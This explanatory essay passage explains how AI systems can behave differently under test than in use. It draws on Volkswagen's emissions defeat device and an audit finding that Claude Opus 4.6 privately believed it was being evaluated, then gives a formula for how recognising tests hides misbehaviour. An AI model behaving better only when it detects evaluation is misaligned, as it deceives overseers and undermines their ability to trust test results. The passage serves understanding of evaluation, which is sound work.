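A system can behave differently in a test than in use, which makes all of these problems worse. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on. The cars had passed repeated tests, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

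Volkswagen's engineers had written that behaviour deliberately. A language model might acquire something similar in training, and Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This does not mean that the model would have behaved worse otherwise. But if a model does behave better whenever it recognises a test, then

rate of bad behaviour in tests = (rate in real use) × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

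A model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. Testers who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see it misbehave once, and could easily conclude that it was an accident.

Shen describes an AI system as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, regardless of who is watching. Such a system could still behave differently in tests than in real use, because the input itself may reveal the test. An invented company with three employees and no past emails does not look like a real one. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for example by replaying real work, but they may not know which details reveal a test.

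A record from actual use avoids some of this. Investigators caught Volkswagen partly because researchers had measured exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory. But months of good behaviour on small tasks may reveal little about what an agent would do with access to a bank's payment system. The bank cannot safely grant that access just to find out, so it needs other evidence about why the agent has behaved well so far. Methods for reading a model's internal activity could provide some, but they are not yet reliable enough to depend on alone.
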